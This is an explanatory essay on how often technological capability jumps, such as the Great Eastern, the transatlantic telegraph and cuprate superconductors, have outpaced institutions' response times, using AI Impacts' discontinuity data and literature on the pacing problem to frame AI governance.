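# How Often Have Capability Jumps Arrived Too Fast for Institutions to React?

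## What counts as a jump, a response and "too fast"

Most measures of what machines can do rise slowly for decades, but occasionally one jumps. The institutions that have to deal with the results, such as safety regulators, parliaments and armies, also vary in speed. Some can act within days, and others need decades to agree on a text. Whether a new capability catches an institution unprepared depends on both speeds. A sudden advance may do little damage if the responsible agency saw it coming and had its powers ready, and even a slow advance can outpace a slower government. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question pressing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain, warned that waiting for firmer evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly.

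### Jumps, faster growth and thresholds

A capability jump, or discontinuity, is progress on a measured ability that arrives many years before the earlier trend would have produced it. AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for abrupt advances, measures jumps in years in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The size of a jump is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose an ability stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The earlier trend would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, so the jump is 95 years.

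AI Impacts reports jumps of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred years or more large. Researchers also have to judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a break from it to be meaningful, because new points often miss a line drawn through sparse or erratic data. A large robust discontinuity is a jump of at least a hundred years from a clear trend.

Two other kinds of change can matter just as much as a jump. To show the difference, the invented example below gives three histories of an attack drone's range, measured in kilometres every five years. The three are identical up to year 10.

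| Year | Steady trend | Jump | Growth-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 15 | 130 | 340 | 140 |
| 20 | 140 | 350 | 160 |
| 25 | 150 | 360 | 180 |

In the jump column, the drone gains 220 kilometres between year 10 and year 15. At the old rate of two kilometres a year, that would have taken 110 years instead of five, so the jump is 105 years. Progress then returns to its old pace, and the drone stays 105 years ahead of the old trend.

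A growth-rate change is a lasting shift to faster progress, with or without a jump at the start. In the last column, the pace doubles after year 10. The year 15 reading is only five years ahead of the old trend, too little for AI Impacts to report, but by year 25 the lead is fifteen years and still growing. Because one odd reading can't confirm a lasting shift, AI Impacts generally waits for a second surprise in a row before it accepts a faster trend, which in this series means year 20.

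On the steady trend, a port 145 kilometres from a hostile coast would come within the drone's range halfway through year 22. The port goes from safe to exposed even though every reading is on the trend line and the size of the jump is zero. This is a threshold crossing, in which steady progress on one dimension has no practical effect until it passes a minimum, and then has a large effect at once. In year 10, anyone with both the chart and a map could have predicted when it would happen. In the column with faster growth, the drone can reach the port early in year 16, almost four years before a cautious analyst would have confirmed that the trend had changed.

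The unit can miss jumps. If an ability stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one step, the formula gives a jump of zero. A trend requires at least two earlier readings, so something wholly new will often fail to register. The result also depends on the metric. A better cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day but barely change the price of cotton.

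### From first signal to working measure

An institution's response has several stages, and any of them can be delayed. It starts with the first usable signal, the earliest evidence that the institution could have obtained, understood and acted on. The institution then formally recognizes the capability in an official statement, hearing or report. The time between the signal and this recognition is the recognition lag. Next, somebody with authority decides what to do, and the decision then becomes a binding measure, such as a statute, an order or a ratified treaty. The measure takes effect when people change their behavior because of it.

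Interested parties can lengthen the recognition lag. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They propose that the first rules on AI should make evidence easier to find, but they do not argue for acting without evidence.

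Delay after a law passes is easier to miss. In 2022 the United States enacted the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A list of statutes would date the American response to 2022, which is too early if a response counts only once companies know what they have to report.

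Some institutions can skip most of the stages because they hold standing power, meaning legal authority that exists before the event. According to *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post that compiles dates for AI regulation, Italy's data protection authority banned OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT within about 120 days of its launch, using powers it already had under the European Union's privacy law. The Union's AI Act, which was new legislation, took years.

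That post, *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, measures lag differently, from the public debut of a capability to its first official recognition, and from there to the first binding rule. Debuts are easy to date, but usable signals often come earlier, and a law drafted before the debut gets a negative recognition lag. The AI Act has a lag of minus 19 months for ChatGPT because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. This makes Europe look readier than it was, since the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to draft a new chapter once the chatbot became popular.

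### Too fast for whom, and for what

Warning time runs from the first usable signal to the moment the capability causes serious harm or disruption. Response time runs from the same signal to a measure that changes what people do. A capability arrived too fast if response time exceeded warning time. Response time starts at the first usable signal rather than at formal recognition because otherwise a ministry that ignored a problem for nine years and legislated in the tenth would appear to have responded quickly.

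With AI, some of the warning time may come from the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in a leading system and when it becomes widely available.

Go back to the port, and suppose its government saw the range chart in year 10 and understood it. On the steady trend it has twelve and a half years of warning. With faster growth it has a little over six. In the jump case, if the new drone first flies in year 13, it has three. The response times below are as invented as the drone:

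- The harbour's safety agency can already order it closed, and needs six months.
- The legislature needs four years to ban the sale of drone engines abroad.
- The army needs seven years to build air defences.
- Negotiators need ten years for a treaty that limits range.

All four institutions respond in time on the steady trend. With faster growth, the army and the negotiators are too late, and with the jump, the legislature is too late as well. The same event can therefore be too fast for a treaty but leave an agency ample time, so a claim that some technology "outran government" is incomplete unless it specifies which institution was too slow.

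It also leaves out what government was supposed to achieve. Closing the harbour, for example, would keep people alive but ruin the port. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* found no agreed definition of adequate AI regulation. The best-known indices count laws, strategies and published frameworks. The post borrows a more useful scheme from the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese, who separates what regulators do, how the regulated then behave, and whether the underlying problem shrinks. Response time, as defined above, ends when behaviour changes. That is a stricter test than counting statutes but a more lenient one than requiring results. Requiring results would be better, but in most cases nobody can measure them.

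A quick response can be a poor one. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, models that find software vulnerabilities with little prompting. Within days the US administration ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models entirely. Weeks later the government had still not explained what prompted the order or why it lifted the restrictions, according to the American Enterprise Institute commentary *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. The order quickly changed what people did, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it reduced any risk.

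### A smooth line that nobody was watching

Critics have a good objection to charting progress. They say that with enough archive work and hindsight, someone will always find a quantity that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, and the Industrial Revolution did too on some measure. But a smooth curve doesn't help a health minister if only a few specialists watched the number climb for weeks, without knowing where it would lead. Large ships may have developed gradually in European yards, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly. On this view, the test is whether the effects hit people before they can observe, decide and act.

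When speed is measured against response time, a smooth trend counts as warning only from the point when the institution could have acted on it. A trend in a company's private files gives a regulator no warning until the information becomes known outside the company. If the trend was public but only a handful of people understood it, deciding when the institution could have acted takes judgement, and hindsight biases the answer towards an earlier date. It therefore makes sense to measure from both the earliest and the latest defensible signal and see whether the conclusion changes.

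But surprise alone does not prove that a technology advanced abruptly. A ministry that leaves public warnings unread for ten years will be surprised when the harm arrives. The capability came too fast for that ministry because of its recognition lag.

*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on AI safety, argues that overseers facing continuous progress can notice critical variables changing faster and slow down or halt, whereas after a discontinuity they are usually doomed. This is right as long as somebody is watching and can stop things in the time left. Another essay, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some authors instead define it as the period in which AI's economic effect goes from modest to transformative. For a parliament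 that needs four years to pass a law, a continuous takeoff lasting eighteen months is effectively a jump.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law and regulation meant to govern it. The standard collection on the subject is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Gary Marchant's own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technological change is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts moving very slowly. As a result, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others by no rules at all.

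One of Marchant's examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. This looks more like careless drafting than science advancing faster than the law, because anyone who read the whole statute could have foreseen the problem.

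Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticises the image of a race, which treats law and technology as two objects at measurable points on one track. Many inventions need no legal response; her example is the electric can opener. She identifies four kinds of problem that can arise: a new activity may need its own rules, as in vitro fertilisation did in some places; it may be unclear how existing rules apply; existing rules may cover too much or too little; or a rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. A court can sometimes resolve an uncertainty without a new statute, so the absence of a new law does not show that the law is behind. A difference in speed does not show this either, because a slow legislature with twenty years of warning may still act in time.

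David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Early ignorance shortens the warning time by delaying the first usable signal. The response time then lengthens because businesses and users have built on the technology and will defend it.

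*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for AI, calling it an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The record of the past half-century shows that technology can be controlled, so Collingridge's dilemma does not hold in its literal form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the dilemma is often less severe. A new machine may cause harm through a familiar mechanism, such as exhaust from combustion, which regulators understand before they understand the machine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, operators built precaution into equipment and training from the start. Even so, regulation in the easier cases usually came late and then caught up, and the article counts this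 as success only where natural systems could withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

Collingridge proposed remedies that don't rely on foresight, but Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma tend to skip them. The remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case for AI under the name "radical optionality". It wants governments to avoid overregulation for now and to build the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they would need later. New information channels would provide the first usable signal sooner. Legal authority granted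 in advance would cut the response time, even for a capability that nobody had predicted.

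## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

The main attempt to count capability jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. It lists ten events, from an Egyptian pyramid to a ceramic superconductor, that each put some technology clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. It is hard to turn these events into a rate because AI Impacts went looking for jumps and had to guess how each trend would otherwise have continued. Its figures for large robust jumps range from 32% to 0.02%, depending on the denominator.

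### Fitting the old trend

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. Some came from readers, who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty. Staff found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. Each suggestion needed a measurable quantity with a historical record, and many failed this test. Around fifty were still pending at the end of 2019. The researchers also avoided measures that nobody cares about. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 fields, including the size of warships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and deaths from syphilis.

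For each new reading, a researcher decides how much of the earlier record still belongs to the current trend, and whether that stretch is a straight line or exponential (growing by a steady percentage). Researchers usually treat records that do not curve upwards as straight lines, and tend to treat ambiguous ones as exponential. They calculate the past rate as the average rate between the first and last readings of the stretch, without fitting a line to the readings. Where a source gives only a range, they take the lower figure and the later date.

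The George Washington Bridge, which opened between New York and New Jersey in 1931, was 132 years ahead of the trend in suspension bridge spans. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. That is 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year. The new bridge had a main span of 1,067 metres, 503 metres longer than the old record. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken nearly 134 years, but it took two.

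Other ways of drawing the trend give very different answers. If spans had grown by a steady percentage between 1826 and 1929, the rate would be about 1.1% a year, and the George Washington Bridge would be 54 years early. If the trend is instead a straight line starting with the oldest bridge in the data, a 32-metre span from 27 BC, the jump is about 1,850 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* notes that the record looks neither linear nor exponential, so the sizes of the jumps, and even the list of bridges that jumped, depend on the fit. When the researchers tried several other straight lines, five of their eight bridge jumps, including the George Washington Bridge, appeared every time.

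The researchers count robust jumps separately because the raw size of a jump can mean little. Columbus's second voyage, for example, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speed, but that trend consists of only two earlier readings. Beauvais Cathedral counts as a 138-year jump in 1569 because it was two metres taller than the tallest freestanding structure then standing, and the record had risen slowly since prehistory. Neither jump is robust. The Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of one height trend and 54 years ahead of another, but only the 54-year jump counted as robust, because it broke a trend of real growth.

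### The ten events

The 38 trends contain 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 are at least a hundred years, 20 are robust, and 14 are both. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, because some events broke more than one related trend. The Pyramid of Djoser broke three measures of structure height, the steamship *Great Eastern* broke two measures of ship size, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight broke one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying bombs.

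The table gives AI Impacts' measurement of the size of each jump. The last column applies exponential growth to the same earlier records for every jump, as in the 54-year figure for the bridge.

| Event | Year | What improved | Old and new record | Jump (years) | Jump on an exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | 8,500 | 8,500 |
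| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size, in old cargo tons | 3,853 to 22,990 | 416 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 14 to 455 knots | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 455 to 35,000 knots | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 17 km to 42 km | 227 | 61 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 to 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
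| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | 564 m to 1,067 m | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight (TNT = 1) | 1.9 to 4,500 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 288 to 10,000 knots | 500 | 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 35 K to 93 K | 140 | 34 |

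Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin produced none in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. The printing press put book production 180 years ahead of its trend, but the data points are a century apart and noisy, so leads of that size are unremarkable. Printing did clearly speed up growth in book output, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

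Growth rates changed sharply about as often as large robust jumps occurred. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts 15 of the 38 trends with a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. The superconductor temperature record, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an institution that has just been surprised by a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to normal. The fast progress may not last, though. Five record-breaking pyramids were built in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

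### One history, several rates

Each of the published rates divides the large robust jumps by something different.

| Measure of frequency | All trends | Trends with at least one such jump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trends with a large robust jump | 32% | |
| Jumps per trend per year, averaged over trends | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Jumps per year, all years pooled | 0.02% | |
| Share of new data points that are jumps | 1.4% | 4.9% |
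| Share of total progress that came from jumps | 14% | 38% |

The 32% is 12 of 38 trends, each counted over whatever period its record covers. It can't be a probability for the next decade, because some records cover a few years and others cover millennia. It also depends on how finely the researchers divided each field into trends. For example, four of the trends measure the height of structures in different ways. Nine of the 21 fields, or 43%, contain a large robust jump.

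The two yearly rates differ fivefold because they weight long, uneventful records differently. If one hypothetical trend had one jump in 100 years and another had one in 9,900, their separate rates would be 1% and 0.01% a year, which average about 0.5%. Pooling the years would instead give two jumps in 10,000 years, or 0.02% a year. Three of the height records start around 10,000 BC and include thousands of years in which hardly anyone recorded anything, and those years dominate the pooled rate. The 0.1% average gives each trend the same weight and is the better guide to a trend picked from the list.

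Even 0.1% may be low for modern trends of this kind. Nine of the ten events, and 11 of the 14 jumps, came after 1850. If all 38 records had run without a gap from 1850 to 2020, they would cover 6,460 years in total, and 11 jumps would be a rate of 0.17% a year. Many of the records are shorter, so the true rate for these trends must be higher. But the early data are so poor that old jumps rarely qualify as robust. The rate also has not obviously climbed since 1800. Grace notes that seven of the nine robust jump-producing events since 1900, counting the smaller ones, had happened by 1960.

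The last two rows of the table do not take time into account. A new reading has roughly a one in seventy chance of being a large robust jump, but such readings account for about a seventh (14%) of all progress, so each is worth around ten ordinary steps. The 14% figure is relevant to forecasting how a technology will reach a distant level of performance, while the 0.1% figure is relevant to judging whether this year's budget is safe.

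For a single trend, a 0.1% chance of a jump each year adds up to about 1% over a decade. An agency that regulates one technology and is concerned with one measure of it could reasonably treat a century-sized jump as a remote possibility. A national government is concerned with many more technologies. Across 100 independent trends with the same rate, it should expect one large robust jump every ten years on average. The chance of at least one in any given year is a little under 10%, and the chance of none in a decade is about 37%.

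Real trends are not independent, because one invention can break several records at once. The ten historical events caused an average of 1.4 jumps each. At that ratio, 100 trends would still average one jump per decade, but the jumps would come in clusters about 14 years apart. The calculation also doesn't identify which of the 100 trends will jump. A government that prepares only for the technologies it considers likely to jump gets less protection than the average suggests.

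### What the count depends on

AI Impacts chose cases because somebody thought they looked abrupt, so it describes its result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose because the researchers studied several trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make the estimate too low. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than the early work had suggested, partly because many appeared where nobody had been looking for them.

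Grace largely relied on personal judgement to decide what counted as robust. Grace expects more careful work to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. That margin is reasonable for errors in the data but too narrow to cover disagreement about which curve fits past growth. If past growth was exponential, five of the ten drop to less than a hundred years ahead of trend, although all ten remain at least ten years ahead (last column of the table of events).

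Linear growth is sometimes a better assumption than exponential growth. Before the intercontinental missile, the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic had doubled in about eight years. Had that continued, aircraft would have been crossing at 10,000 knots by 1985. None came close, so the 28-year figure understates the missile's jump. Steamship progress could have passed for either linear or exponential in 1919, but Korzekwa points out that later crossings by ship showed it was linear. The linear figure of 351 years is therefore the better measure of the jump made by the first flight. A forecaster at the time who assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by only about a century.

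The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The second worked about as well as a good cable on land. Anybody following the project in 1865 would have learned nothing by extrapolating from the speeds of ships and the first cable. They would have asked when someone would pay for a cable that worked. Korzekwa uses the case to distinguish describing how a record changed from reconstructing what people could have predicted. The investigation mostly does the first, so a large jump in its tables doesn't prove that people at the time were surprised.

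Ship size is the field where the choice of curve matters most. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the largest ships of the Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. With straight lines and exponentials, the researchers found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in tonnage, and six in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. With a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical, they found none above ten years in either. Their formula for the year *t*, with *c* and *d* as constants, is:

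tonnage = (1 / (*ct* + *d*))^(1/3)

If that is right, one divided by the cube of tonnage should fall in a straight line, and it roughly does. The line reaches zero around 1869, when the formula gives ships of infinite size.

The hyperbola helps explain the earlier part of the record, where ships kept arriving ahead of an exponential trend because growth itself was speeding up. Near the end of the record, it is misleading. The *Great Eastern* was a civilian ship, which the researchers compared with the naval record because they lacked a full series of merchant ships. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. However, 11 years was the largest lead any ship could have had in 1858, because the hyperbola rises to infinity by 1869. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or exceeded its gross tonnage until 1901, so the small lead over the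 hyperbola does not show that the ship was almost on schedule.

About half of the 88 jumps come from naval ships and tall structures, so the total depends on how many versions of those two records the researchers happened to include. The 14 large robust jumps are less affected, because only five of them come from those fields.

A different objection concerns what the trends measure. AI Impacts sorted them by how close they come to the purpose of the technology. A "feature" is a good quality that is not the main point, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" approximates the point of the activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A "value proxy" also accounts for costs. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including two large ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7 jumps each, including 0.3 large ones. None of the six trends in product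 performance had a large jump.

Many of the ten events look less impressive on these broader measures. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable was slower than a ship for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Even nuclear weapons, which were almost 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, but governments still could not ignore them. An institution needs to know which feature of a technology can do harm by itself, and the technology's overall value to its users is often a poor guide to that.

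Finally, measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes large ones nearly impossible in fast-moving fields. The number of transistors on a chip long doubled every two years, and at that rate a hundred-year jump is an improvement by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion. Even a ten-year jump is a factor of 32. In a trend that grows by 1% a year, a hundred-year jump is only a factor of 2.7. The absence of hundred-year jumps from a computing trend is therefore not reassuring, because a sudden thirtyfold improvement could disrupt many plans and still count as only about a ten-year jump.

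### Counts that did not start with jumps

A better estimate would start from technologies chosen for reasons unrelated to jumps. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, from candle making and condoms to radar and robotics. The list's editors weren't selecting for jumps, although they presumably favoured inventions that people remember. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 possibly had one, and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

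Sempere made these judgements by eye and admits that somebody interested in jumps may see too many. To allow for this, Sempere assumed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones. That leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of the cases that people had picked because they looked abrupt. Eight of the 50 technologies were also among AI Impacts' cases, and three of those eight contained a large robust jump, which gives the one-third assumption some support.

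Sempere also estimated the average wait for a technology's first big jump. Counting from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, the wait was 88 years, or a chance of roughly 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that eventually jump, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. It leaves out printing, whose jump came before 1750, and it depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait is 1,055 years and the rate is about 0.1% a year. Sempere rounded the 8% up to 10% and multiplied it by the 1% to get a yearly chance of about 0.1% for a technology about which nothing else is known.

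AI Impacts arrived at the same number, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Its figure describes measured trends that were likely to jump, while Sempere's describes whole technologies and would change severalfold with a different cutoff or starting date. Still, it is useful to know that the rate did not fall to almost nothing across a broad list. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump from 10% to about 30%, and the yearly chance, if such a jump is to happen at all, to 2%. Sempere based these estimates on a forecaster's intuition, without a formal method.

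Grace had listed the distribution of step sizes as an open question. If steps of all sizes follow one known pattern, researchers can use the many small ones to estimate how often to expect large ones. The closest academic work is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). It starts with yearly costs for 66 technologies, selected mainly because data existed, and analyzes the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Most are chemicals, with some energy technologies, computer hardware, household goods, milk, beer and DNA sequencing.

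Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of fading. To test the model, they picked a past date, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this for every possible date and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

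The model also predicts how large forecast errors should be. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error τ years ahead, scaled by the technology's own volatility, grows in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*, where *m* is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from shocks after the forecast, and the τ²/*m* term from error in the estimated drift. Real errors grew at about this pace, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. The predictions fitted well once Farmer and Lafond let a shock in one year carry over into the next. After rescaling, the errors for very different technologies followed a single bell-shaped distribution, with little sign of the heavy tails (extra extreme errors) that frequent jumps would produce. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

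The model implies that jumps on AI Impacts' scale are very rare for costs. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year on average, with a typical yearly shock of 15%. For it to jump ten years ahead of trend in a single year, the shock would have to be nearly seven times the typical size, which is extremely unlikely under a normal distribution. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, but only roughly in proportion, so a ten-year jump was about as unlikely for them.

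This fits the finding that features jump more than performance does, since unit cost is closer to overall value than a feature like bridge length is. But it is weak evidence against rare, large jumps, because the 53 cost records add up to only about 1,000 years of data. If each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a century-sized jump, we would expect one in the data, with a 37% chance of finding none. Farmer and Lafond's results do give planners reason to put some trust in ordinary cost forecasts, and they show how large the errors are likely to be.

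## Why jumps happen and whether they could be foreseen

The yearly rate of 0.1% applies when nothing else is known about a technology, but usually somebody knows more. Most of the jumps on AI Impacts' list have a recognizable cause, and the advance notice these causes provide ranges from years to almost none.

### Aircraft, rockets and the width of an ocean

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest Atlantic liner averaged in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. For 16 years aircraft became faster and flew further without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and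 Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. The record rose to about four times its previous level because it now reflected all the speed that aircraft had gained since 1903.

No one could have foreseen this from the record for ships. Liners took eight or nine days in the 1860s, and the *Mauretania* took four and a half days in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*. Anyone who extended that trend to 1919 would have predicted a slightly faster ship. Even the first crossing by air was misleading. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew took more than ten days to cross in several hops, far longer than a good liner. But their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours.

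An observer who charted the range and speed of aircraft could have done much better, using range to estimate roughly when an aircraft could cross the Atlantic and speed to estimate how big the jump would be. The *Daily Mail* also gave a public clue in April 1913, when it offered £10,000 for a non-stop flight. That was six years before anyone won the prize, although the First World War suspended the contest for most of that time.

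The same method would have worked for the intercontinental missile, and more precisely, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance *R* away has an average ground speed of √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles that is about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's estimate. The fastest aircraft on the route had flown at 288 knots. A rocket with half the necessary range would already have reached 71% of the required speed, but it would not have appeared in the transatlantic record. Grace concludes that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that delivery speed would jump when rockets reached intercontinental range.

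AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities) gives an economic reason to think thresholds matter less than these cases suggest. If a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second, manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money barely changes. But the speed of the bullets still jumps, and the higher price doesn't make the gun any less dangerous to the people it is used against.

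### A material that theory seemed to forbid

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and over the next 75 years they found materials that superconducted at gradually higher temperatures. The standard theory, from 1957, appeared to limit superconductivity to temperatures below about 30 kelvin. In 1986 the physicists Bednorz and Müller, who had switched from studying metal alloys to oxides three years earlier, found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. The 140-year jump came in 1987, when a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin. Another passed 100 kelvin the same year.

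A chart of record superconducting temperatures would not have helped anyone foresee the jump before 1986, and the theory would have made them more confident that none was coming. The usable signal was the 35-kelvin ceramic, which gave about a year's notice. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists it as a 26-year jump, but Grace does not count that jump as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The ceramic was the most important warning in the record, yet it looks like noise if judged only by the size of the step. It mattered because it exceeded a supposed temperature limit with an unexpected kind of material, which left researchers with many similar materials to try.

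Expecting a jump after every scientific surprise would be an overreaction. Grace glanced over a list of the twentieth century's basic discoveries and saw about 70 of comparable importance, but probably far fewer that immediately gave anyone a new capability. Of the ten large robust events, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly came from a basic discovery.

### Somebody decides to pay

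Iron hulls allowed much larger ships than wood did. World History Encyclopedia explains that a ship's volume grows with the cube of its dimensions but its surface only with the square, so doubling every dimension gives eight times the room for coal and passengers but only four times the surface. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer behind the *Great Eastern*, had already used this principle in an earlier ship, the *Great Britain*. He wanted the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 people to Australia without refuelling, and the finished ship had about six times the volume of any other afloat.

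AI Impacts attributes the Great Eastern's jump in ship size to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions. The Far East route never had enough traffic to employ the ship, so its owners sent it to America instead. They expected one voyage there to earn $700,000, but it earned $120,000, while interest cost them $5,000 a day. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no American dry dock was big enough for the repair.

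In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere looked at length instead of tonnage and put the ship about 40 years ahead of its time. An observer in the early 1850s who understood iron and Brunel's geometry could have known that such a ship was feasible. But most feasible things go unbuilt when there is no demand, and a chart of ship sizes could not have shown that Brunel would find investors for this one. The clearest signal was the construction itself, which began in 1854 (Ocean Liner Curator, *SS Great Eastern*), four years before the launch.

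The Atlantic telegraph depended even more on one backer. Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, put in a good deal of his own money and kept forming new companies. The team behind the 1858 cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, which contributed to the cable's failure. The public then lost confidence, and Field could not raise enough capital until 1864. In 1865 the *Great Eastern*, by then a cable ship, had paid out 1,062 miles when the cable snapped and the end sank. It laid a working cable the following year.

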